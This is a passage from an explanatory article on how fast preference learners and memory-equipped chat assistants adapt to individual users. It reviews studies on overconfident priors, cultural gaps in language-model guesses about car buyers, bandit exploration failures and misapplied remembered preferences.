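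Individuals can also be far from their own society's average. Suppose a society's average is 0.5 above the world average, and one member's preference is 1 above the world average. The label halves this user's initial gap, and the number of observations needed to bring the average gap within 0.25 falls from 12 to 5. For a compatriot whose preference is 0.5 below the world average, the label doubles the initial gap from 0.5 to 1, and the number of observations needed rises from 4 to 14. Part of this rise occurs because the label also strengthens the prior slightly, by reducing the variation assumed around the starting guess.

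### Priors that are too confident

So far, *τ*² has matched how much people really differ. If their preferences have a variance of 1 but the assistant assumes 0.25, *k* rises from 4 to 16, and the user who starts 2 away needs 112 observations instead of 28. Language models may well make this error, since the people they simulated in a study by Abels and colleagues agreed with each other too much.

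A large amount of data about other people doesn't justify a strong prior about a new user. Neuenschwander and colleagues point out that patients from earlier trials are worth a smaller number of new patients, because trials differ. Similarly, data on ten million people can estimate the average preference almost exactly, but individual preferences still vary around that average. If *σ*² is 4 and *τ*² is 1, even perfect knowledge of everyone else is worth only 4 observations of the next user.

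Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, calculated how many observations a prior effectively adds or takes away. They simulated 20 observations and used a prior with a nominal strength of 4. The prior was worth about 4 extra observations when its centre was one prior standard deviation from the truth, and about 6 when the centre was exactly right. When the centre was four standard deviations away, using the prior was like losing about 9 observations, so the learner did about as well as it would have with 11 observations and no prior. Their measure combines squared error with posterior uncertainty.

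Users four standard deviations from the centre of the prior are common when the prior is overconfident. A user who starts 2 units from the centre is two standard deviations away if the true standard deviation across people is 1, but four away if the assistant assumes it is 0.5.

Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jump Start or False Start?* what happens when a system gives a language model's guesses too much weight. They had models simulate people's choices, such as between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. They trained a recommendation system on 1,000 to 10,000 of these simulated choices, then tested it on the choices of real survey respondents. With 10,000 choices simulated by GPT-4o, the system made 11.5 percent fewer wrong vaccine recommendations than when it started with no data.

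The researchers then reversed some of the simulated choices at random. The prior still helped when they reversed 30 percent, but only slightly at 40 percent. Reversing half of the answers to a two-way choice makes the whole set random, so it contains no information about anyone. Yet the system did 3.9 percent worse with 1,000 of these random answers than with no data, and 7.8 percent worse with 10,000. In effect, it had treated them as strong evidence that people hardly care which vaccine they get.

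Bayley and colleagues also replaced up to 70 percent of the simulated choices with random ones, which did no harm in the vaccine test. They conclude that random errors are less harmful than reversed preferences. But with only two options, about half of the random choices match the originals, so replacing 70 percent of the choices changes only about 35 percent. Reversing a similar share also did no harm in that test.

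Priors sometimes did harm even when they hadn't been deliberately corrupted. For choices between holiday destinations, starting with unaltered choices simulated by the model Qwen 3 led to 1.4 to 2.5 percent more errors than starting with no data. All the respondents were American, so the experiment didn't measure how much larger the losses would be for users from societies that the models have learned less about.

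One remedy is a prior with heavier tails than a bell curve, which treats distant users as unusual but not nearly impossible. A bell curve pulls harder on the estimate as the evidence moves further from the centre, while a heavy-tailed prior's pull weakens once the conflict is large. The estimate for a distant user who gives consistent signals can therefore become accurate after fewer observations. The drawback is that the prior helps typical users less. In one of Neuenschwander and colleagues' examples, a bell curve carries as much information as 100 observations, and a heavy-tailed prior of the same scale carries as much as 67.

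### What one answer reveals about other questions

The formula treats each preference separately, but preferences are often related. Someone who likes blunt comments on their writing may also like blunt advice about their career, so an assistant could learn about the second from the first. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) makes the general point that when quantities are related, the number of observations a prior is worth depends on the whole pattern of correlations.

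The calculation for two questions resembles the one for societies. If people's preferences on the two have a correlation of *r*, knowing a person's preference on one reduces the uncertainty about the other by a fraction *r*². If *k* is 4 for both, even unlimited evidence about writing is worth only 1.3 direct observations about career advice when the correlation is 0.5, but about 17 when it is 0.9. Evidence from several related questions can also add up, so a long history may help a model infer a lot about a topic that never came up.

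However, the assistant also needs a prior about which preferences go together, and this can be wrong for some societies too. An assistant might assume that strictness about talking at the movies always goes with strictness about laughing in the park, contrary to the pattern in the survey of everyday norms. Its predictions about laughing in the park would then get worse as it learned more about attitudes to talking at the movies. Only evidence about laughing in the park could correct the mistake.

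### When a system observes only the options it offers

The calculation also assumes that evidence keeps arriving whatever the assistant predicts. But a recommender system learns mainly about what it has recommended. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) explains that an option the system has ruled out generates no data that could correct the prior.

Suppose a system has established from many observations that a user likes one type of suggestion 50 percent of the time. It has never tried a second type, and it always offers the type it rates higher. If the user would like the second type 60 percent of the time but the prior estimate is 40 percent, the system never offers it. The number of observations of that type, *n*, stays at zero, and the estimate stays 20 percentage points too low however long the user keeps the account.

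Overrating an option does much less harm than underrating the best one, which can leave the user worse off on every occasion. If the prior for the second type is 60 percent and the true rate is 40, the system offers that type, the user is often disappointed, and the estimate falls. With a prior strength of 4, the estimate typically drops below 50 percent after about five tries, so the user gets only a few poor suggestions.

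An assistant that drafts text can correct a wrong prior more easily if it sees what the user does with the draft. If a host adds a line asking guests to take off their shoes, the assistant can learn from the edit. But if the host copies the note elsewhere before adding the line, the assistant learns nothing and may take the lack of complaint as approval.

Statisticians study this problem using "bandit" models, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward from its pick. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that starts with data from a related but different setting. The learner assumes a limit on how much each option's average reward differs between the two settings, and allows for that much error before ruling out an option.

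They found three regimes, which depend on the old average for the option that is now best. In their simulation, the best option had a true average reward of 0.6, the second best had 0.5, and the learner allowed for an error of 0.05:

- If the old average for the best option was 0.58, adding 0.05 gave 0.63, which is above the option's true average. The old data helped, and the learner kept its strongest guarantee.
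- If the old average was 0.49, adding 0.05 gave 0.54, which is too low but still above the second-best option. The guarantee was weaker, though the learner still did better than one without old data.
- If the old average was 0.40, adding 0.05 gave 0.45, which is below the second-best option. The learner had no guarantee and picked the second-best option on almost every one of 100,000 rounds.

The learner in the third case had 500 old observations of each option. Losses stayed moderate when an earlier learning system had collected the old data, because that system had mostly avoided the option that looked poor and so left less misleading evidence about it. Prevost and colleagues add that a fixed amount of old data can't mislead the learner forever, but 100,000 rounds is far longer than most people would wait.

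How much error the learner allows for therefore matters a great deal, and the learner can't work this out from the old data alone. Prevost and colleagues prove that a learner that must perform well however different the old setting was can't benefit from the old data. So a developer has to assume some limit on how wrong the prior can be. A limit chosen by testing on users in one country could be too small for users in another, and the system's own data might not reveal this if the system never offers the option those users would prefer.

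Some algorithms deliberately keep trying options that look worse. Thompson sampling, a common one, picks each option with the probability that it is the best, according to the current posterior. An underrated option still gets tried occasionally, but a confident prior can make this very rare. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves an upper bound on the reward lost by using the wrong prior. The bound grows with the square of the number of rounds. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the wrong and correct priors never differ by more than one percentage point in the probability of any event, the loss is at most 2 over ten rounds. By 50 rounds the bound equals the largest possible loss, 50, so it is no longer informative, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

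Language models that choose among options themselves can fail to explore even in very simple cases. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three fairly small models by having them repeatedly recommend one of three items of clothing. Each item always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The models also received a description of the user's preferences and the climate, suggesting which item should do well.

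The researchers scored losses from 0, for always picking the best item, to 1, for always picking the worst. A standard algorithm that ignores the items' names scored 0.15. When the description pointed to the best item, the models scored between 0.04 and 0.07. When the researchers swapped the rewards so that the description pointed to the worst item, the scores rose to 0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for OLMo-3.1-32B. Each score averages only ten runs, but a misleading prior clearly raised losses much more than a helpful one lowered them.

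The models explored more when the rewards were negative numbers, even though the differences between the options were the same. A model that receives a mildly positive reaction to a poor suggestion may therefore stop looking for a better one. When Austin and colleagues warned the models that names could be misleading and told them to explore, the models tried more options. This usually reduced losses when the names were misleading but increased them when the names were helpful.

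## How fast do preference learners adapt in experiments?

Experiments show how closely real learners match the updating formula, and how much depends on where they start.

An early household example is TidyBot, a robot built by Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. They pointed out that where things belong depends on personal taste and cultural background. The user tells the robot where a handful of objects go, and a language model turns these examples into a general rule, such as putting light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. On a benchmark of such problems, the system chose the right place for 91 percent of objects that weren't among the examples. In an earlier benchmark, *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots had to tidy a house according to where people typically put things. TidyBot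 instead tested how quickly a robot can learn to depart from those defaults.

Preference learners can adapt quickly to how a person tidies, because someone who sorts clothes by colour does so nearly every time, and a language model has already learned the kinds of rules people use. A choice between cars reveals less about the buyer's preferences, because they weigh price, fuel, speed and brand at once and may choose differently next week.

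### Turning a language model's guess into a prior

In the first section, Arcanjo and colleagues used a language model to guess what a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. They tested the same method, Agentic-Priors, on seven sets of real people's choices. Two came from a 2012–13 survey of new-car buyers, 384 in the United States and 448 in three Chinese cities. Each buyer answered 15 questions, each a choice among three vehicles that differed in fuel type, price, running cost, acceleration and the brand's country of origin.

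The statistical learner assumes that a buyer attaches a weight to each attribute. A car's appeal, *V*, is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights, and

probability of choosing a car = exp(*V* of that car) / sum of exp(*V*) over all the cars on offer

These weights have no natural unit, so the researchers prompt the language model for amounts of money, such as how many more dollars or yuan a particular buyer would pay for a hybrid than for an otherwise identical gasoline car. They fix the average weight on price so that one standard deviation of price is worth one unit of appeal, and convert the other answers at the same rate. With that weight, a buyer choosing between two cars that differ only in price, by one standard deviation, picks the cheaper one 73 percent of the time. If a hybrid costs one standard deviation more than an otherwise identical gasoline car, and the language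 model's answer is that same amount, the predicted chance that the buyer chooses the hybrid is 50 percent.

The researchers centre the prior on the converted weights, giving each weight a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They compare this with an uninformed prior that has the same spread but is centred on zero.

Arcanjo and colleagues set the spread around the language model's guesses themselves because the model was far too confident. When they asked it for a plausible range around each amount, they had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the learner learned the Swiss travellers' preferences as quickly as it did with their own spread. With the model's original ranges, six observed choices lowered the log-loss, which penalises confident errors, only from 0.88 to 0.84. With the researchers' spread, it fell from 0.85 to 0.62. The starting guesses were about equally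 good, so the difference came almost entirely from how readily the learner revised them.

### American and Chinese car buyers

The researchers set aside 100 buyers in each country for testing. They gave the language model a short profile of each buyer, with facts such as age, income, daily mileage and access to charging. They also fitted a "population prior" to the choices of the remaining buyers in the same country. Before the learner had seen any of a test buyer's own choices, the results were:

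| Starting point | US accuracy (%) | China accuracy (%) | US log-loss | China log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 33.6 | 36.3 | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| Language model, with buyer's profile | 52.3 | 43.6 | 0.989 | 1.150 |
| Language model, without profile | 56.5 | 44.6 | 0.962 | 1.077 |
| Population prior, with buyer's profile | 64.1 | 50.1 | 0.789 | 0.987 |

With profiles, the language model's prior raised accuracy by 19 percentage points in the United States but by only 7 in China, where its log-loss was also worse than the uninformed prior's. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the car the buyer chose, so a learner can guess right more often and still score worse if it is too confident when wrong.

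The log-loss figures are weak evidence that the language model understands American buyers better than Chinese ones. Giving each of the three cars an equal chance would score 1.099, and the uninformed prior did no better. The language model's Chinese score corresponds to a typical probability of 32 percent for the chosen car, compared with 33 percent under equal chances, and random variation could easily produce that difference. The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out the profiles and told the model only that the person was a car buyer in urban China. Personal details may have made the model more confident without making it better informed, but the results with and without profiles did not differ by a statistically clear amount in either country.

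The gap in accuracy is larger, but much of it arises because Chinese buyers' choices were harder to predict. Even a learner with a population prior, built from several hundred other Chinese buyers, reached only 50 percent. If the population prior marks what a good starting guess can achieve, the language model delivered 61 percent of the possible improvement in the United States and 53 percent in China. That difference is much smaller than the one between the raw gains of 19 and 7 points, and with 100 test buyers per country it could easily be due to chance.

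The Chinese choices seem to have been harder to predict more because individual buyers chose inconsistently, from less settled preferences or less careful answers, than because buyers disagreed with each other. If buyers had disagreed but each had chosen consistently, their own earlier choices should have helped a lot. Yet 12 of a buyer's own choices raised the accuracy of a population prior without profiles only from 50.5 to 55.3 percent in China, compared with 64.0 to 72.8 percent in the United States. This evidence isn't conclusive, because 12 choices are few for estimating more than a dozen weights.

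Arcanjo and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the result can't be explained by an American developer. But the tests of DeepSeek's models showed that a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee Chinese assumptions, and the prompts about Chinese buyers were in English. The researchers tried six other models on the American buyers, and five came within 3 percentage points of Qwen's accuracy. They didn't try any of the six on the Chinese buyers, so nobody knows whether another model would have done better there.

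The researchers also didn't tell the model that the two-country survey dated from 2012 and 2013, although they did give the year, 2019, for a separate survey of American electric-car buyers. The model may therefore have described today's buyers. China's electric-car market has changed enormously since 2013, so some of the model's apparent errors about Chinese buyers could come from the missing date. Repeating the test with the date in the prompt would be easy.

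### How soon the head start fades

As the learner observed more choices, the advantage over the uninformed prior fell to between 1 and 3 percentage points for the Chinese buyers. For the American buyers, an advantage of at most 4 points remained after 12 choices. In three of the other data sets, about trips in London, electric cars and beer, a single choice closed the gap in accuracy, but the gap in log-loss lasted longer.

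A learner can still have more to learn when the remaining advantage is small. After 12 choices, the learner that started from the language model's guess predicted about 67.8 percent of the American test choices correctly and 54.2 percent of the Chinese ones. Its log-loss for the Americans had fallen to 0.764, better than the 0.797 that the population prior without profiles scored before any personal choices. For the Chinese buyers, it had fallen only to 1.006, slightly worse than the population prior's starting score of 0.985. By this measure, knowing how a few hundred other Chinese buyers had chosen helped predictions at least as much as the language model's guess plus 12 of the buyer's own choices.

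Arcanjo and colleagues fitted population priors to surveys of different sizes and found that small surveys were enough to beat the language model. In log-loss, the survey overtook the language model at about 7 American buyers or 6 Chinese buyers. In accuracy, a survey of 2 Americans was already ahead, and it took about 3 Chinese buyers. Measured by the amount of local data needed to match it, the language model's guess was therefore roughly as useful in China as in the United States. A company that could interview ten local customers would gain little from using the language model's guess instead.

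The language model also can't easily indicate which preferences go together, and this slowed the learner down. Agentic-Priors treats the weights as independent, so when a choice reveals a taste for low running costs, the estimate of the buyer's taste in brands doesn't change unless the cars on offer also differed in brand. The population prior includes the correlations between weights. When the researchers kept the language model's guesses but used the population's spread and correlations, cold-start accuracy hardly changed, but learning sped up on six of the seven data sets. For credit cards, accuracy after 11 choices rose from 70.9 to 77.5 percent. For the Chinese car buyers, it rose by only half a point, which again suggests that noise was the main obstacle there.

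### Learning how other people differ

Other researchers train learners on many people's judgments of text, so that the learner doesn't have to start from nothing with a new user. These judgments are usually comparisons, in which a user sees two answers and picks one. A reward model learns from such comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers use its predictions in post-training. An ordinary reward model makes the same prediction for everyone.

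*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several personalization methods with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new user. The best was Group Preference Optimization, which is trained in advance on many users to infer a person's preferences from a few examples. With these small amounts of data, it performed almost as well as a model trained only on the user's own comparisons, about 100,000 of them. A simpler method, which reused the reward model of the existing user with the most similar preferences, did only marginally better than making the same prediction for everyone.

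This fast adaptation was measured with existing reward models standing in for people. A reward model always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas Dong and colleagues suggest that real people are unlikely to be more than about 90 percent consistent. Because the simulated users' answers contain almost no noise, a learner needs fewer of them. Thirty comparisons is also a lot to ask of someone who only wants help with a short note.

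In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a model to find a few dozen features of text on which people's tastes differ. For a new user, the model keeps these features fixed and estimates only how much the user likes or dislikes each one. They tested it on 500 simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties. It adapted well from 30 comparisons, and with only 10 it predicted about 70 percent of a new user's choices.

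Barreto and colleagues put the same 10 comparisons in the prompts of two older language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and neither did better than chance. This may be partly because few people have strong feelings about adverbs, so the models' knowledge of human tastes didn't help. But Arcanjo and colleagues found a similar result with real choices. When they put a buyer's past choices in Qwen's prompt and had it predict the next one directly, it learned more slowly than the statistical learner on four data sets, including both sets of car buyers, and fell up to 17 percentage points behind. Evidently, a model can provide a useful starting guess and still be poor at revising it.

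In another test, Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model without recording who had made each comparison, then let it adapt to individuals by reweighting what it had learned. It did no better than a model that didn't adapt. Pooling everyone's ratings had apparently removed the distinctions it needed to tell users apart. If the same happens in commercial post-training, a model could lose the ability to adapt quickly before release.

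They also worked out how the number of raters affects a learner's reliability for new users. Suppose *m* raters judge *n* pairs each. When there are many raters, their bound on the gap between the learner's error on the training data and its error on new users is roughly proportional to

√((*within*/*n* + *between*) / *m*)

Here *within* is how much the learner's error varies among one person's comparisons, and *between* is how much its average error varies from person to person. More comparisons per rater shrink only the first term. For example, if *within* is 4 and *between* is 1, the value is 0.32 for 1,000 comparisons from 10 raters and 0.07 for one comparison each from 1,000 raters.

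This result assumes that new users come from the same population as the raters. If all 1,000 raters live in Ohio, the bound doesn't apply to a user in Ankara. The learner could also lack features that matter to that user. If the raters all take a certain level of formality for granted, the learner can't discover from their comparisons that formality matters, and adjusting weights can't add a feature that training never found.

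### The users a learner serves worst

Averages over users can hide slow or failed adaptation. One of the eight simulated users in Dong and colleagues' experiment disagreed with the others so often that a majority vote matched only 33 percent of that user's choices, when random guessing would have matched about half. The vote matched 93 percent of choices for the user it fit best. An ordinary reward model trained on all users' comparisons together failed in the same way for the user who often disagreed.

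A separate reward model trained only on the minority user's comparisons protected that user's preferences. The method with the best average accuracy, which combined each user's data with patterns shared across users, protected them only in part. Sharing data helps most people but hurts unusual ones, as does a prior centred on typical users. So a developer who picks the method with the highest average accuracy may end up with one that adapts less well to the people the default served worst.

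Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with "meta reward modelling" in *One Adapts to Any*. They trained a starting model that should need only a small adjustment to suit a new user, giving extra weight to users whose preferences it still predicted badly after adjustment. They tested it on two data sets of real people's judgments. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,287 people, with about six conversations per person, and the other contains 40 people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

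The gains were small for people who weren't in the training data. On PRISM, the best version predicted 65.2 percent of choices, compared with 64.2 percent for a single model used for everyone. On the Reddit summaries, after 50 comparisons from each new person, it predicted 69.6 percent, compared with 67.8 percent. Part of these gains came from a newer underlying model. Most of the other personalized methods did no better on PRISM than the single model.

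PRISM has only about three conversations per person, which gives any method little data to learn from. The Reddit summaries have a different limitation, which is that raters mostly agree. Dong and colleagues used five of the most active raters from the same source and found that a majority vote already matched between 81 and 87 percent of each rater's choices, so even a perfect learner couldn't gain much by telling them apart. These modest results with real people are therefore compatible with the fast adaptation in simulations, where researchers often build in strong disagreement and perfect consistency.

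For the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method was right only about 38 percent of the time. Leaving out the extra weight for difficult users lowered this by less than a percentage point. A score below 50 percent may mean that the model learned the opposite of these users' preferences, as with Dong and colleagues' minority user, or it could be largely bad luck. If the model were right 65 percent of the time for every user, and each user supplied ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37 percent. On the Reddit data, where each person made thousands of comparisons and luck matters much less, accuracy also dropped sharply for the hardest users, but the researchers report scores below 50 percent only for PRISM.

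To find out who is really badly served, researchers would need more comparisons from each person, or a way of grouping people that doesn't depend on their scores. They could group people by culture or country, but few of these studies break down their results that way. The survey of car buyers is the exception, but it covers only two countries and one kind of purchase. Dong and colleagues and Barreto and colleagues relied mainly on simulated users, who have no country or culture. PRISM was collected partly to study how well models suit different cultures, but Cai and colleagues report only averages and results for the worst-served users overall.

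It is therefore unknown whether learners need more observations of people from societies that models have less information about, or how many more. A published average would barely show the problem. If a learner reached 75 percent accuracy for 95 of 100 users and 40 percent for the other 5, its average would be 73 percent. Even a clear gap between countries would be hard to interpret, because a worse starting guess, noisier answers and greater disagreement among a country's people all slow learning, and each calls for a different remedy.

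### Asking a few good questions

A learner can also ask the user directly instead of waiting for choices to accumulate. Language models have been poor at this. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) told 21 models to find out how simulated users wanted a problem explained, and allowed up to five turns. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, their answers suited the users less well than answers written without asking questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ask better questions.

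In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small statistical model called CAPE to choose which questions to ask a user. CAPE is first trained on complete profiles of many users to learn which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, it selects the question that would most reduce its uncertainty, uses the reply to update its estimates of all the other preferences, and repeats. In their example, a user who rejects a conversational tone is next asked about formal definitions, while one who likes it is asked about humour. After five questions, CAPE predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer.

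Bose and colleagues scored answers from 0, for a generic answer, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8 across four kinds of problem. A language model trained by trial and error to ask questions, but rewarded only for the final answer, averaged 68.5. It often asked everyone the same questions, whatever they replied.

Writing for the average user in the data, without asking any questions, scored 75.5 overall and between 72 and 82 depending on the type of problem. This beat the trained questioner and came within about 5 points of CAPE. Five well-chosen questions closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the average profile and the true one. Knowing how preferences correlate mattered more than choosing the questions well. Five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones, but without the learned correlations, accuracy stayed close to that of the average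 profile however many questions the system asked.

CAPE's speed therefore depends on its prior, which came from profiles written by language models. Bose and colleagues took the profiles from *PrefDisco*, where GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 generated 100 personas and their preferences. One persona is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi who grows herbs on her balcony. For a percentage problem about a school party, her profile lists preferences for gardening analogies, storytelling, simple language and patience with repetition, and includes a low score for familiarity with algebra. Li and colleagues describe a human check in which three computer science graduate students judged which kinds of preference were relevant to a task, but not whether someone like Lan would have the preferences in her profile.

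Some of the correlations CAPE learned may be true of people everywhere, such as that those who want detail also like worked examples. Others may be language models' stereotypes about age, occupation or nationality. The test can't distinguish between them, because the simulated users who answered CAPE's questions came from the same source as the profiles it learned from. Bose and colleagues also used separate problems for training and testing but didn't separate the personas, so some "new" users may have been personas from training paired with a new problem. With real users, a false correlation could lead CAPE to skip a question whose answer would correct the error.

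## Do chat assistants with memory learn as fast?

Most learners in the previous section kept an explicit estimate of what each user wants and revised it after every choice. A chat assistant with memory usually keeps text instead. The software around the model saves or summarises past conversations and adds some of that text to the next prompt. The model stays the same between sessions, so wherever that text contains nothing relevant to the new request, the model uses the same default as on the first day.

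### What memory adds to the prompt

Some assistants search their stored notes for those that resemble the request. As the first section described, this can easily miss a remark about a slipper rack when the request is about wifi. Others keep a running summary. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues did this in a five-day trial at Google DeepMind (*Tailored to you*, 2026). After each day's conversations, they generated a new summary of everything so far and put it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. For another group, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn questionnaire answers into a description of the person, so a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task".

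Such summaries tend to omit the numbers that the updating formula needs. With a prior strength of 4, an ideal learner moves 20 percent of the way towards a user's apparent preference after one observation and 75 percent of the way after twelve. A note that the user "prefers gentle comments" could be based on one observation or twelve. The model also has no developer-set value of *k*, so it may give the note too little weight or too much.

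There is some reason to expect models to handle this well, since predicting the next word often requires working out what kind of text the prompt comes from. *Everything Is Prediction* explains how this can amount to Bayesian updating within the prompt. It also reports that real models only partly pass tests of this idea. For example, their predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, whereas the average in the formula does not.

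Gupta, Corona and colleagues report more encouraging results in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Models shown a series of flips of a biased coin broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mainly from poorly calibrated priors. But each flip bears directly on a single unknown, the coin's bias, while a person's choice of flight depends on several preferences at once.

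### Five rounds of choosing flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one a simulated user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 users had a fixed attitude to each feature, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. They compared it with an ideal learner that began with no assumptions about the user and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

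| Who recommended the flights | After round 1 (%) | After round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 58 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' actual choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to copy the ideal learner | 57 | 76 |

The ideal learner gained 23 percentage points between the first round and the last. Without special training, Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 6, and GPT-4.1 Mini gained 2. Gemma 2 9B gained nothing, even with 30 rounds instead of five.

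Besides having an overly strong prior, Gemma evidently didn't use some of the information it had picked up about the user when recommending flights. Its recommendations were right only 38 percent of the time even when the researchers gave it a written description of what the ideal learner had concluded about the user, which is much like a good memory summary. But when they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences itself, without that description, and calculated the best flight from its ratings, the result was right 48 percent of the time. For a small model like this, better notes may do little to improve the answers.

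Gemma was also less accurate for users whose preferences were further from its prior. After five rounds, its accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for each unit of distance, and users were up to about 2 units away. An ideal learner with a wrong prior would also start out worse for these users but would gradually catch up.

With real people, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people being predictable, since most want cheaper flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* also notes that models without special training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant that does this will seem well personalized to most travellers. But someone who would pay extra to leave in the morning will keep getting recommendations for cheap flights, however often they choose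 something else.

Training helped a great deal. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on 6,240 short series of recommendations by the ideal learner, including its wrong guesses. This worked better than training it on the flights that users actually chose, probably because the right answer in an early round often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, while the ideal learner's guess is based on the evidence so far. Adding random mistakes to the correct answers didn't have the same benefit. Training on the ideal learner's recommendations also improved Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37 to 66 percent for hotels and from 54 to 73 percent for products in an online shop.

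A model can learn to adapt to users reasonably well from a teacher whose starting assumptions are wrong. When the researchers gave the ideal learner the opposite of Gemma's assumptions about travellers, the Gemma model trained to copy it still reached 66 percent on flights after five rounds.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later reconstructed each trained Gemma model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and calculated which flight those beliefs favoured. The model trained to copy the ideal learner made recommendations about as good as its beliefs allowed. The model trained on users' choices had more information about the user than its recommendations reflected, though this gap was smaller than in the original Gemma.

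Current models may well learn faster, since all the untrained models in the table date from 2025 or earlier and the largest open one improved the most. Still, the results show that a language model can have all the relevant choices in its prompt and learn almost nothing from them.

### Changing only the names

Even an accurate record of past choices doesn't help if the assistant has only tried one option. In the clothing version of the experiment, misleading descriptions led models to keep recommending the wrong item. In another version, Austin and colleagues named the three options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The rewards were always 75, 50 and 25, and the prompt included the average reward so far from each option the model had tried.

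When "Highest" was the best option, OLMo-3.1-32B chose it essentially every time, for a loss of 0.00, the best possible. When the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options, it still chose "Highest", and its loss was 1.00, the worst possible. Its record correctly showed an average of 25, but it had never tried the other options, so it had nothing to compare that with. Qwen3-32B's loss rose from 0.01 to 0.90, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose much less, from 0.15 to 0.22. When the options had meaningless codes for names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as a standard algorithm, so they could explore when the names were uninformative.

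Few real options have names as misleading as these, and each result comes from only ten runs. But when the researchers used subtler names, in this case flattering and unflattering adjectives, swapping them still raised OLMo's loss from 0.10 to 0.90. An assistant that helps with wedding speeches might likewise favour a style it labels "heartfelt" over one it labels "formal". If it only ever drafts heartfelt speeches and the user politely accepts them, its memory will contain only evidence that the user likes them.

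### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Models can also rely too heavily on what they remember. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. A memory search finds the preference because it and the request are both about music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

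The researchers built a test of 953 such cases. Each paired a request with a remembered preference, and the model had to decide whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it, or play no part. When it should play no part, people answered correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 percent for GPT-4.1, 12 percent for GPT-5 and 6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. All four models had explicit instructions to consider whether the preference applied. The three larger models scored much higher, between 82 and 96 percent, when the preference should determine the answer.

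Real memories contain many preferences, which makes the task harder. When the prompt listed three to eight irrelevant preferences, people dismissed all of them in 75 percent of cases. The models did so in at most 12 percent, and GPT-5 never did.

The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because judging whether a preference is irrelevant or merely minor is partly a matter of taste. But the models made similar mistakes when they wrote full answers, rarely overlooking a relevant preference but often using an irrelevant one. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the evidence is weak. They tested only four models, and the smallest did worst when there was a single preference to ignore.

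Customs are easy to misapply in this way because they depend so much on the situation. Suppose a user mentions that they address their parents-in-law by formal titles. If an assistant stores this as "prefers formal address" without recording whom it applies to, it may later write a stiff birthday message to the user's oldest friend.

Telling the model to be careful may not help. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the model used every preference correctly in 48 percent of cases with an ordinary prompt, but in only 13 percent when reminded to check whether each one applied. The researchers reached 73 percent with a method that estimates how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to count. For example, a user who wanted a strong rhythm would probably have asked for one rather than for help sleeping.

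### When a profile helps

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short user profile improves an assistant's answers. Seven models each answered 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese chat assistant, with and without the user's profile. The profile covered age, schooling, stage of life, type of device, use of AI, habits of giving feedback, and whether the user lived in a big city, a town or the countryside. Another model, trained on real users' preferences between answers, compared the two versions. In a separate test, this model agreed with users' preferences 82 percent of the time when it could see the profile, about as often as human annotators did.

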